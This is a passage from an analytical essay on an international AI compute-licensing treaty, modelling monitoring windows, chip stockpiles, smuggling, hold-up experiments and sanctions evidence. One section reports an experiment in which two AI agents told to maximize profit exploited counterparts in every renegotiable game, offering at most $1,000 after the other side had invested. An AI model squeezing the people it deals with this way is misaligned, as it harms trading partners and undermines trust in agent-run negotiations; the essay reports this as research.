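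Both countries then pause their work on stronger AI but keep buying chips, so their total compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. The time it needs to catch up, which is the leader's response window, is 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

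Monitoring has to catch enough violations within the window to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1.0. If inspectors find a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they miss it for w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay when

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5.

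This requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383, which means a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So m can't exceed about 0.056, and the window has to be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

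If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. If both countries commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

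A follower catches up sooner when its compute is similar to the leader's. If the two had equal compute and the follower were six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at Gan's original monitoring cost. This is awkward for Plan A, which deliberately helps China catch up by publishing research and narrowing the gap in compute. But the same openness should make monitoring cheaper, and at half the original cost those two rivals could at least begin an agreement.

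Plan A's timetable may give it longer than 19 months. Forethought quotes a supplement to the plan in which compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, slightly faster than Gan assumes. In the supplement, growth then slows to about 60 percent a year, the middle of its range. At that rate, compute would take about 57 months to grow as much as it does in the first 18.9 months at Gan's rate. Those 57 months are close to the length of the planned pause. But the pause would begin with far more compute than exists today, so even on the first day, the follower might need less than 12 months to catch up.

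Gan calls the payoffs and costs illustrative, so 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. The game also covers one decision at a time and leaves out false alarms, repeated renewals and renegotiation. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first. The clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead is itself dangerous.

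### Two threats for different levels of danger

In Gan's game, a country punishes its rival by restarting its own research, and it will do so only if it prefers racing to letting the rival pull ahead. In Gan's full simulation, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

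A victim is more willing to switch off the violator's chips when it fears a race, so this option has nearly the opposite weakness. A country with both options would therefore have a believable threat at more levels of risk than a country with only one. This is the best theoretical argument for mutual licensing, and it holds even if, as Davidson objects, the victim may sometimes prefer to race.

Revocation could also prolong cooperation if it hurt the violator more than a race would. Suppose a violator caught in time gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0. Gan's formula then requires a window of only 4.4 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 31 at the original monitoring cost. If the violator sees only a 50 percent chance of revocation and expects a race otherwise, cooperation lasts until about month 26.

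### How long a license could last

If inspectors find a violation the day after a renewal, the violator can keep computing for almost the whole term. The license term therefore adds to the response delay, and Gan's condition limits how long it can be:

**license term ≤ catch-up time − required window − time to decide**

Gan's response restarts the leader's program, while revoking licenses stops the follower's. Either response has to take effect before the follower catches up. The table gives the longest total delay, in months, that meets this deadline, assuming that a violator caught in time does no better than in a race.

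| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Longest delay at Gan's monitoring cost | Longest delay at half that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 5.7 | None | 2.3 |

If governments need two weeks to decide, the license could last about 4.6 months at the start of the pause but only 1.2 months a year later. Quarterly licenses would be slightly too long by month 6, and monthly ones soon after month 12. By month 18, officials would have only about six days to decide, even if the chips stopped as soon as they did. A treaty that fixed the license term at signing would gradually become less effective, so the term should shorten on a schedule as compute grows. Cheaper monitoring would help more than faster decisions, since halving its cost adds almost three and a half months to the permitted delay at every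 date.

Short license terms would not stop a secret project on unlicensed chips, and they become hard to run safely if progress is as fast as Davidson fears. Guarding against a one-day burst of research would require licenses lasting perhaps six hours. Each chip would then need about 7,300 renewals over five years, and keeping its risk of a wrongful cut-off to 5 percent over that period would allow only one error in about 142,000 renewals. Under mutual licensing, a country whose chips were wrongly cut off would have to decide within hours whether its rival had made a mistake or was attacking.

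## Theory and data: stockpiles and substitute chips

A licensee that fears losing its license can prepare by buying more chips than it needs while it is still licensed, or by finding suppliers the licensor does not control. Both raise A, the value of the licensee's best alternative, and so reduce how much it would lose if the license were revoked.

In the data-center example, with V = 15 and A = 4, deterring a violation worth G = 3 required q × r of about 0.27. If a reserve of chips raises A to 10, the licensee has only 5 to lose and q × r must reach 0.6. At A = 12 it must reach 1, so the licensor would have to detect and punish every violation. Above 12, even guaranteed revocation would not deter the violation.

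### Why compliant buyers hoard

A large reserve does not prove that its owner plans to cheat. Suppose a reserve that raises A from 4 to 10 costs 1 to buy and maintain. It is worth buying for any licensee that expects more than a one-in-six chance of losing its license, for whatever reason. When any of three states could refuse renewal, a compliant licensee had a 54 percent chance of losing access within five years, which would make the reserve worth about 3.2. Making revocation easier to trigger therefore encourages licensees to build reserves, which make revocation less effective.

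The reserve also protects the licensee against hold-up. With A = 4, a licensor that extracts half the difference takes 5.5 and leaves the licensee with a loss of 0.5. With A = 10, it takes only 2.5, and the licensee gains 1.5 after paying for the reserve.

Economists worked on this problem after the OPEC oil embargo of the 1970s. *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1977) models a single seller that sets a price in each of two periods, and a government that can buy extra in the first period and release it in the second. Suppose consumers would take 100 units if the price were zero, and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price. Without a reserve, the seller charges $50 in both periods. With a reserve and a 5 percent discount rate, it charges $51.70 in the first period, and the government stores 27.6 units. When the government releases them in the second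 period, the seller faces less demand and cuts its price to $36.20.

The buying country gains 7.7 percent from this and the seller gains 6 percent. The seller can never lose, because it could keep charging $50 and would receive some of its money earlier. Chipmakers are in a similar position, because a rush to buy before new controls start brings their sales forward. This gives them a reason to lobby for a long gap between the announcement of controls and their enforcement.

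The result changes if the seller can credibly threaten in advance to withhold all supply in the second period. The seller then charges about $65.60 and makes the buyer take almost 66 units up front, in return for free supply later. This leaves the buyer worse off than if nobody could store anything. A buyer that expects a credible threat therefore does better to build its reserve before the seller can make one, which for compute means before the treaty takes effect.

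Reserves strengthen a buyer's bargaining position even if no embargo ever happens. Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, start from the facts that competition does not fully determine the price of oil and that nobody can enforce a long-term delivery contract across a border. The price then depends partly on how well the buyer could withstand an embargo. Both facts also hold for frontier chips, so a licensee with a reserve can expect better terms at every renewal.

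In a later model of repeated dealings between the United States and OPEC, Ahn (2007) finds that a large enough American oil reserve could deter the cartel from restricting output indefinitely. The reserve does not have to cover every need. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, even the original target of a billion barrels would not have given full protection.

This literature is written from the buyer's point of view, so it treats a weaker embargo threat as a benefit, but a weaker threat makes it harder for a licensor to enforce a safety commitment. Nichols and Zeckhauser find that two independent countries together store less than 60 percent of what a single buyer would, because each benefits from the lower price that the other's reserve brings. This limit on hoarding disappears when the licensor can cut off one licensee at a time. A Chinese reserve does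 not help a data center in the Gulf, so each licensee has the full incentive to hold its own.

### Chips last, but they fall behind

A reactor uses up its fuel reserve on a fairly predictable schedule, while a chip keeps working, typically for three to six years according to Epoch AI. But the rest of the world keeps adding chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025.

The earlier estimate of what a licensee loses when exports stop did not account for chips wearing out. If every chip lasts exactly four years and the licensee's purchases grew 2.5-fold a year until the cut-off, about 86 percent of its working chips would be less than two years old at that point. Few of its chips would therefore fail in the next two years.

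| Years after exports stop | Chips still working | Share of the fleet it would otherwise have had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 38% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 62% | 4% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Under an export ban, a company that only wants to keep serving its present customers loses 4 percent of its capacity in the first year, while a company racing to build the best model ends up with over 60 percent less capacity than it would have had. The ban is therefore a strong threat only to the second company. An operating license could stop all of a company's chips within one license term, whatever the company's aims.

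Old chips fall behind faster in some kinds of work than these percentages suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A fleet that matched the world's total capacity at the start of that year and added no chips would have had 38 percent of the world's ordinary computing capacity by the end, and 22 percent of its capacity for agentic inference.

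Storing finished chips is therefore poor insurance, since they age without earning anything. A licensee is better off running every chip it can get and treating the whole fleet as its reserve. Inspectors who look for crates of unused chips may find none, even though A has risen.

### How many chips are already outside control

No AI chip in wide use has an operating license, so the existing stock would be outside a licensing system on its first day. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which they can trace 15.7 million to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

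Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest possible secret cluster.

The counts are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and it tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to divide that half among them. The data cover five chip designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, according to Epoch AI. The ownership figures ran to the end of 2025. New capacity is growing so quickly that the stock in December 2026 must be much larger.

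Counting chips also hides big differences in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei to make 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. A treaty that limited each side to a set number of chips would therefore favor whoever made the most powerful ones.

A million missing chips would be about 5 percent of the 20.2 million, and a much smaller share in a few years. That is reassuring if a violator needs to outpace everyone else, but less so if it needs only a fixed amount of compute. A million chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, all in one place and at full speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 28 hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand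 such chips, which would fit in an ordinary-looking building, could exceed that limit in about 12 days.

### China's hoard and its own production

Chinese firms have already responded to the threat of losing supply by stockpiling. TechCentral, a technology news site, reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions of dollars hoarding Nvidia chips. Chinese firms also built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, according to Epoch AI. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

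Memory is more like fuel than finished chips are, because a factory uses up each stack when it builds a chip. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. The stockpile therefore gave Huawei about two years, during which Chinese memory makers began to expand.

The mix of Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 shows how much Huawei still depends on outside supply:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
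|---|---|
| Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Remaining stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips thus rely on memory that China stockpiled or smuggled. The 1.5 million chips would provide less than 4 percent of the compute Nvidia ships in the same year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The 1 percent figure excludes chips with ordinary memory, and both figures exclude other Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

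More memory would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output, because the bottleneck shifts from the amount of memory to the computing power per unit of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold.

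Smuggling finished chips has mattered more so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so China has access to more compute than it holds.

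These figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's output in 2026 would increase that total by more than 40 percent, but China would still fall further behind the United States. A is therefore rising quickly for Chinese users that need a fixed amount of computing, such as a hospital or an online shop, but slowly, if at all, for a developer that wants to lead the world.

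### Did controls speed up substitution?

Critics of export controls argue that a threatened customer becomes a competitor. Epoch AI describes how this could work. Scarcity pushes Chinese developers to use Ascend chips, and in doing so they expose faults in Huawei's software. Huawei fixes them, which makes its chips more attractive to the next developer. Nvidia improved its own software through the same kind of feedback.

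Chinese companies show signs of this adaptation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says they responded to the constraints by finding more efficient ways to run models. Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis also expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the number of silicon wafers it starts each month for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, warn that each added layer of monitoring may shorten the period of dependence that makes controls effective.

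The counterargument is that China would have reduced its dependence on foreign chips anyway. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, Chinese regulators banned its purchase, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to IFP, an American think tank. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has sometimes approved foreign chips only for companies that also buy domestic ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They expect the Nvidia sales that Washington approved in January 2026 to serve as a stopgap while China builds its own supply. If Beijing limits its dependence even when foreign chips are available, selling more of them will not preserve much leverage.

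The substitutes also remain poor for the most demanding work. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still generated most of its models' output on Western hardware. McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain.

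Nobody knows how much export controls have changed China's chip production, because nobody can observe a China that never faced them. But the controls include two policies with different effects. Restrictions on chips increase Chinese demand for domestic ones, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment limit how many good chips China can make. So far, supply has limited production more than demand has, which suggests that the controls have raised China's effort more than its output.

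A licensor that wants to keep A low would therefore have to control memory and chipmaking machines as well as finished chips. Keeping A low would also get harder over time. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic circuits vertically in its Ascend chips in 2030, which could partly make up for its less advanced factories. Epoch AI's forecasts of a lasting gap extend only to 2030, and an agreement like Plan A would run for another decade after that.

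### Better algorithms and downloaded models

A licensee can also get more out of the chips it already has. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Newer hardware explains only part of that fall, so a licensee that couldn't add new chips would still see some smaller gain.

Efficiency gains improve licensed chips as well as substitutes, so they do not always weaken the license. If they doubled both values in the data-center example, V would be 30 and A would be 8, and the licensee would have 22 to lose instead of 11. The threat of revocation weakens when the licensee's needs are limited. If a service is worth at most 15, however much compute it has, doubling A leaves 15 − 8 = 7 at stake, and q × r must rise from 0.27 to 0.43.

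Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues list two, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and estimate that training them took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, respectively. A licensee that has saved a copy keeps it after revocation. That copy may be nearly as good as continued access for a bank or a hospital, but it is much less useful to a developer trying to overtake its rivals, because they have it too.

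Plan A would create another kind of reserve. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Every country would in effect have a stockpile of banned methods that grew each year, and Forethought points out that a violator could put them all into use almost at once.

Davidson suggests steering legitimate research toward algorithms that work well only on very large clusters, and designing chips and software so closely together that the software runs badly on other hardware. A hidden project with old chips would then gain little from a stolen or published method. Of the suggestions here, this one would do the most to lower A without locating any chips, but it requires researchers to pass over good methods because they need little compute.

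### Plan A's stored compute

Plan A also includes physical reserves. In its scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. A shutdown would spare the older compute that countries keep in "cold storage", which is divided as it was before the deal, with 80 percent held by the United States, 8 percent by China and 12 percent by the rest. According to Forethought, a mutual shutdown would therefore reduce China's compute from roughly half of America's to a tenth.

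This makes China's threat less believable than America's. In the earlier model of a victim choosing between a race and a shutdown, a country that valued the shutdown at 0.25 preferred it only if a race carried more than a 36 percent chance of catastrophe. If China's small reserve lowers that value to 0.15, the required chance rises to 62 percent. If America's large reserve raises its value to 0.35, the required chance falls to 10 percent. The United States could also draw on its larger reserve if it broke the deal itself. That makes it harder to deter, and China would be right to suspect that the United States could withstand a shutdown it triggered on a pretext.

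The one-to-ten ratio probably overstates China's disadvantage. Davidson expects China to have caught up by then in algorithms and most likely in chip technology, and it has a stronger industrial base from which to rebuild. The stored chips, if they dated from 2030, would also be ten years old in 2040 and would have needed maintenance.

The stored compute would do little for either economy. By Forethought's figures, total compute would grow about 10,000-fold by 2040, so a reserve equal to the pre-deal total would be around a ten-thousandth of what the shutdown destroyed. The reserve matters mainly for the race that might follow, where each side compares its compute with its rival's.

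Equalizing the reserves would fix the imbalance, but to keep China at its 2040 ratio after a shutdown, the United States would have to scrap 66 of its 80 units of stored compute. It would be giving up most of its protection against China breaking the deal, for China's benefit.

### Shrinking the reserve

Suppose the licensee in the data-center example has a reserve that raises A to 10, and the licensor wants to remove half of that increase.

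| Measure | V | A | q × r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 15 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Register old chips and move half into monitored sites | 15 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Shorten license terms | 15 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Cap all deliveries | 12 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Cap spare chips only | 15 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Exchange half the old chips for licensed ones | 15 | 7 | 0.38 |

**Registration** constrains A only if somebody can then turn the chips off. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence and challenge inspections to find chips, and then gather them in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors could cut the power to such a facility from a single point. They also note that most chips would enter the system through owners' declarations when the agreement began. Owners would be tempted to leave some out, for the same reason they built a reserve. But if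 no new chips leaked out of the system, most of the undeclared ones would wear out within about six years.

Short license terms prevent a licensee from saving up unused permission to compute, but they don't restrict chips that don't need a license. They also increase the risk of wrongly cutting off a compliant licensee, which gives it more reason to keep such chips.

**Caps on deliveries** are easy to get wrong. The January 2026 US rules limit shipments of certain chips to China to 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users, so the permitted amount rises with American sales. A cap on all deliveries also reduces V, because a licensee with fewer licensed chips has less to lose. A better rule would tie deliveries to the power and cooling a licensee has ready, so that it receives enough chips to fill its data centers and none to stockpile.

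**Buy-backs** are easier because chips age quickly. Nvidia's 2026 chips are on average about four times as powerful as an H100, by Epoch AI's figures, so a licensor could replace every four H100s with one new chip and an operating license without reducing the owner's computing power. At about $40,000 a chip, replacing a million H100s would cost some $10 billion. The owner would also want payment for giving up the insurance its old chips provide against losing its license. If it sees a 20 percent chance of losing the license, giving up 3 units of A means an expected loss of 0.6. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is only 0.15, so a licensor with a record of leaving compliant licensees alone could pay less. Owners with no plan to cheat would be the most willing to trade. The last few hundred thousand chips would probably cost far more than the first, or not be for sale at all.

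## Laboratory experiments and sanctions statistics

The calculations so far assume that licensors and licensees think several moves ahead and care only about their own payoffs. Experimenters can check those assumptions by paying people to play a hold-up game. Statistics on economic sanctions cover the choices of real governments, but not under controlled conditions.

### Promises and threats for eight dollars

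In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) anonymously paired students at the Stockholm School of Economics. One student, the seller, could spend 60 Swedish kronor (about $8 at the time) to create 100 kronor. The other, the buyer, then proposed how to split the 100. If the seller rejected the split, both got nothing and the seller lost the 60.

As in the earlier hold-up examples, theory predicts that the seller won't invest, because the buyer can get away with offering almost nothing once the 60 is spent. Messages shouldn't change this, since nothing forces the students to keep their word.

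| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer to investors | Investors' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 49 | −13 |
| The seller, with the investment | 33 | 64% | 63 | −6 |
| The buyer, before the investment | 30 | 53% | 70 | +9 |

Even without messages, about a third of sellers invested. The most common offer was 80, which repaid the seller's 60 and divided the remaining 40 equally. But trusting a silent buyer lost money on average, and investors made a profit only when the buyer could make a promise first. (The rise from 35 to 53 percent could be chance. The rise to 64 percent probably isn't.)

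Ten sellers invested after an explicit promise of 70 or 80, and all ten buyers kept their promises. Threats were much less effective. Nine sellers warned that they would reject any offer below a stated amount, and four buyers complied. Of the five sellers who were offered less, only one carried out the threat. One seller who had demanded at least 80 accepted 30.

A licensor promises not to exploit the licensee's investment, as the buyers did. It also threatens to revoke the license, which would hurt both sides, as rejecting an offer does. If states behaved like these students, a licensee would have less reason to fear hold-up than theory suggests, but also less reason to fear revocation.

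The samples are so small that one threat carried out in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. Still, if promises and threats were equally reliable, a gap as large as ten out of ten promises kept and one out of five threats carried out would occur only about once in 270 tries.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by supposing that people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. A buyer who promised to offer 80 can avoid both by keeping the promise, but a seller who threatened to reject an offer of 50 has no way to avoid both. If the seller rejects the offer, the seller ends up with −60 and the buyer with 0. If the seller accepts, the seller ends up with −10 and the buyer with 50. The gap is 60 either way, so carrying out the threat costs the seller 50 kronor without making the outcome any fairer.

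This explanation may not apply to a licensor, which has not sunk its own money into the data center and often loses less from revocation than the licensee. The experiment tested threats only from the weaker party. Its designers suggest testing the reverse, with threats from someone in a kidnapper's position and promises from someone in a hostage's.

The same economists ran a version in which each side names the amount it wants, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than is available. Without messages, investment was low and the pairs coordinated badly. *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) found that sellers did at least as well when the buyer sent the message as when they sent it themselves.

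### Four contracts

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, ran a larger experiment, with 960 participants. A seller could spend €8 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from €10 to €22. Four of the treatments differed in what happened next:

- With no contract, the buyer named a price and the seller accepted or rejected it.
- Under a fixed-price contract, the sale went ahead at €15 whatever the seller had done.
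- Under an option contract, the buyer could buy at €15, and otherwise there was no sale.
- Under a renegotiable option, the buyer could buy at €15 or let the option lapse and offer a different price.

Only the plain option should work in theory. The buyer will pay €15 for an adapted product worth €22 but not for an unadapted one worth €10, so the seller spends €8 on adapting it and earns €7. If the buyer can renegotiate the price, it lets the option lapse and offers €1, which the seller accepts because the €8 is already spent.

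Under the renegotiable option, people invested in 67 percent of pairs, compared with 42 percent with no contract. That is far more often than theory predicts. Hoppe and Schmitz think the €15 became a reference point, a benchmark for what each side felt entitled to. Ordinary fairness can't explain the increase, because a fair-minded buyer would offer the same price with or without a lapsed option. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, tested this idea separately and also found that an initial contract strongly affects later behavior.

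The plain option resembles a license that the licensor can only renew on the agreed terms or revoke, while the renegotiable option resembles one that the licensor can also reopen to ask for more. If officials react as these participants did, writing the renewal terms into a treaty would protect licensees somewhat, even if no court could stop the licensor from demanding different terms.

### The same contracts between AI agents

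In October 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues gave these contracts to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*). They told each agent to maximize its own side's profit and set the game in 96 business scenarios, such as adapting a water treatment unit to fit one aquarium. The agents played 1,440 games, each a single encounter.

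| Contract | Theory | People who invested | AI agents that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.5% (22 of 53 pairs) | 0% |
| Fixed price | 0% | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Option | 100% | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | 0% | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |

The researchers also tried mentioning $15,000 as a common, non-binding price. The agents ignored it and again invested nothing. When the researchers told buyer agents that the seller had already adapted a unit worth $22,000, the buyers offered at most $1,000.

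The agents might have remembered the textbook answer, so Yao and colleagues changed the numbers. In one version, the option price was so low that the buyer would buy even an unadapted unit, and adapting it only added cost. All 48 sellers in that version declined to adapt. Removing the instruction to maximize profit did not change investment.

Only two models took part in these games, and every game was a one-time deal, so the agents had no reputation to protect. The researchers expect that reputation and repeated dealings could make renegotiable contracts useful again. But the result suggests a risk for any government that lets AI systems handle license renewals, because treaty wording that relies on people's sense of fairness may not restrain an agent that calculates what it can extract.

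In both experiments, the investment mainly benefits the other party. Yao and colleagues cite earlier theory in which an option can protect investments that benefit the investor instead, even if the parties can renegotiate. A data center is usually this kind of investment. Safety measures are more like the investments in the experiments, because a licensee that installs monitoring equipment pays for it while much of the benefit goes to the licensor. Fear of hold-up may therefore reduce spending on safety more than spending on data centers.

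### From students to governments

An experiment can disprove the claim that nobody invests without an enforceable contract. It can also compare contracts that differ in a single term, which historical cases almost never allow. But it can't estimate r, the chance of revocation after detection, for Washington or Beijing.

The obvious difference is the size of the stakes. The student who rejected an offer of 50 kronor gave up about $6, whereas officials who revoke a license could start a trade war. Officials also act for other people, who may punish them for being too generous or too harsh.

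Governments have advisers who can work out the last move of a game, which should bring them closer to the theory's predictions. They also deal with each other for decades. The experimenters deliberately excluded such repeated dealings by letting each pair meet only once, so their results cannot show how much reputation strengthens a threat. Sanctions provide better evidence on this question.

### Nuclear programs that never began

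In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that threatened sanctions against countries trying to build nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that sanctions have since failed to stop nuclear weapons programs already under way but have discouraged other countries from starting them.

The study combines statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of US nonproliferation sanctions and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programs. Nearly a dozen countries began such programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher.

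In Miller's account, the most important factor is how much a country depends on the United States for trade and security. In the deterrence condition, a dependent country has a large V − A. If it expects sanctions, it doesn't start a program, so it never appears on a list of sanctioned countries. The countries that do start a program have little to lose, and sanctions rarely persuade them to stop.

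Suppose 20 countries would each gain 10 from building a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and would lose 30 under sanctions, while the other five would lose only 4. If q × r is 0.5, the expected losses are 15 and 2. The first fifteen don't start a program, but the other five do, and they continue under sanctions. Anyone who studies only the sanctions that were imposed finds five failures in five attempts, although the threat prevented three-quarters of the programs.

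This is a selection effect. The visible cases are unrepresentative because the threat affected which ones became visible. The same would be true of compute licenses. If a licensor revoked five licenses and none of the violators backed down, the threat of revocation could still be restraining dozens of other licensees. A licensor that judged its policy by those five cases might abandon it even though it was working.

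A hidden success is also easy to claim without proof. Countries that rely on American protection may want nuclear weapons less, so the gain G could be lower for them regardless of sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan already depended on the United States when they began their programs, which suggests that protection alone was not enough to keep them from seeking weapons. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken effect in 1970, and supplier countries were tightening their export rules. With so few programs to study, statistics can't fully separate these influences from the effect of sanctions.

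Other specialists have received Miller's argument fairly well. In a 2019 ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, the political scientist Julia MacDonald called its emphasis on US sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence."

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds from the cases of Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat can also stop an existing program if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Under a compute license, the published penalties and small early cuts described above would make countries less likely to underestimate that risk.

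For compute, the dependent countries are those that buy nearly all their chips from American firms and have no domestic supplier. China, the licensee that worries American officials most, has substitutes and a stockpile, so Miller's result is less reassuring about China. It is more reassuring about companies and smaller states that might otherwise help a violator.

Overusing sanctions can also weaken them. Writing for CNAS, Miller (2019) recommended giving countries prompt and meaningful relief when they make a deal. He also recommended putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with them, which could mean lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons too. Both steps would ease the assurance problem that South Africa and Iraq illustrated.

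### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known estimate of how often economic sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), in which Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 cases since the First World War and judged 40 of them successful, or about 35 percent. The political scientist Robert Pape reexamined those 40 cases in 1997 and accepted only 5 as successes. He concluded that force had settled 18, that the target had made no real concession in 8, that 6 were not economic sanctions at all and that 3 were unclear. By his count, the success rate is about 4 percent.

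Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Hufbauer and colleagues count sanctions as successes when they contributed to a result alongside other pressure, whereas Pape counts only those that succeeded without force. Pape's definition is more relevant to a compute treaty, because supporters present revocation as an alternative to an attack.

But neither figure is a good estimate of how well a license deters violations, because most of these sanctions tried to make a government reverse something it had already done, which is harder than persuading it not to begin. They are better evidence of whether a violator would return to compliance after losing its license, and that evidence is discouraging.

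They also provide little information about threats that worked. Sanctions hurt both sides, so two governments that can predict the outcome should settle before sanctions start. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore argues that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, and finds strong support in data on sanctions with economic or regulatory goals. Cases that ended at the threat stage also brought larger concessions than cases in which sanctions went ahead.

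Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions, and 40 give in. It then sanctions the other 60, and 6 of those give in. A list of imposed sanctions would show a 10 percent success rate, but the policy as a whole would have succeeded 46 percent of the time.

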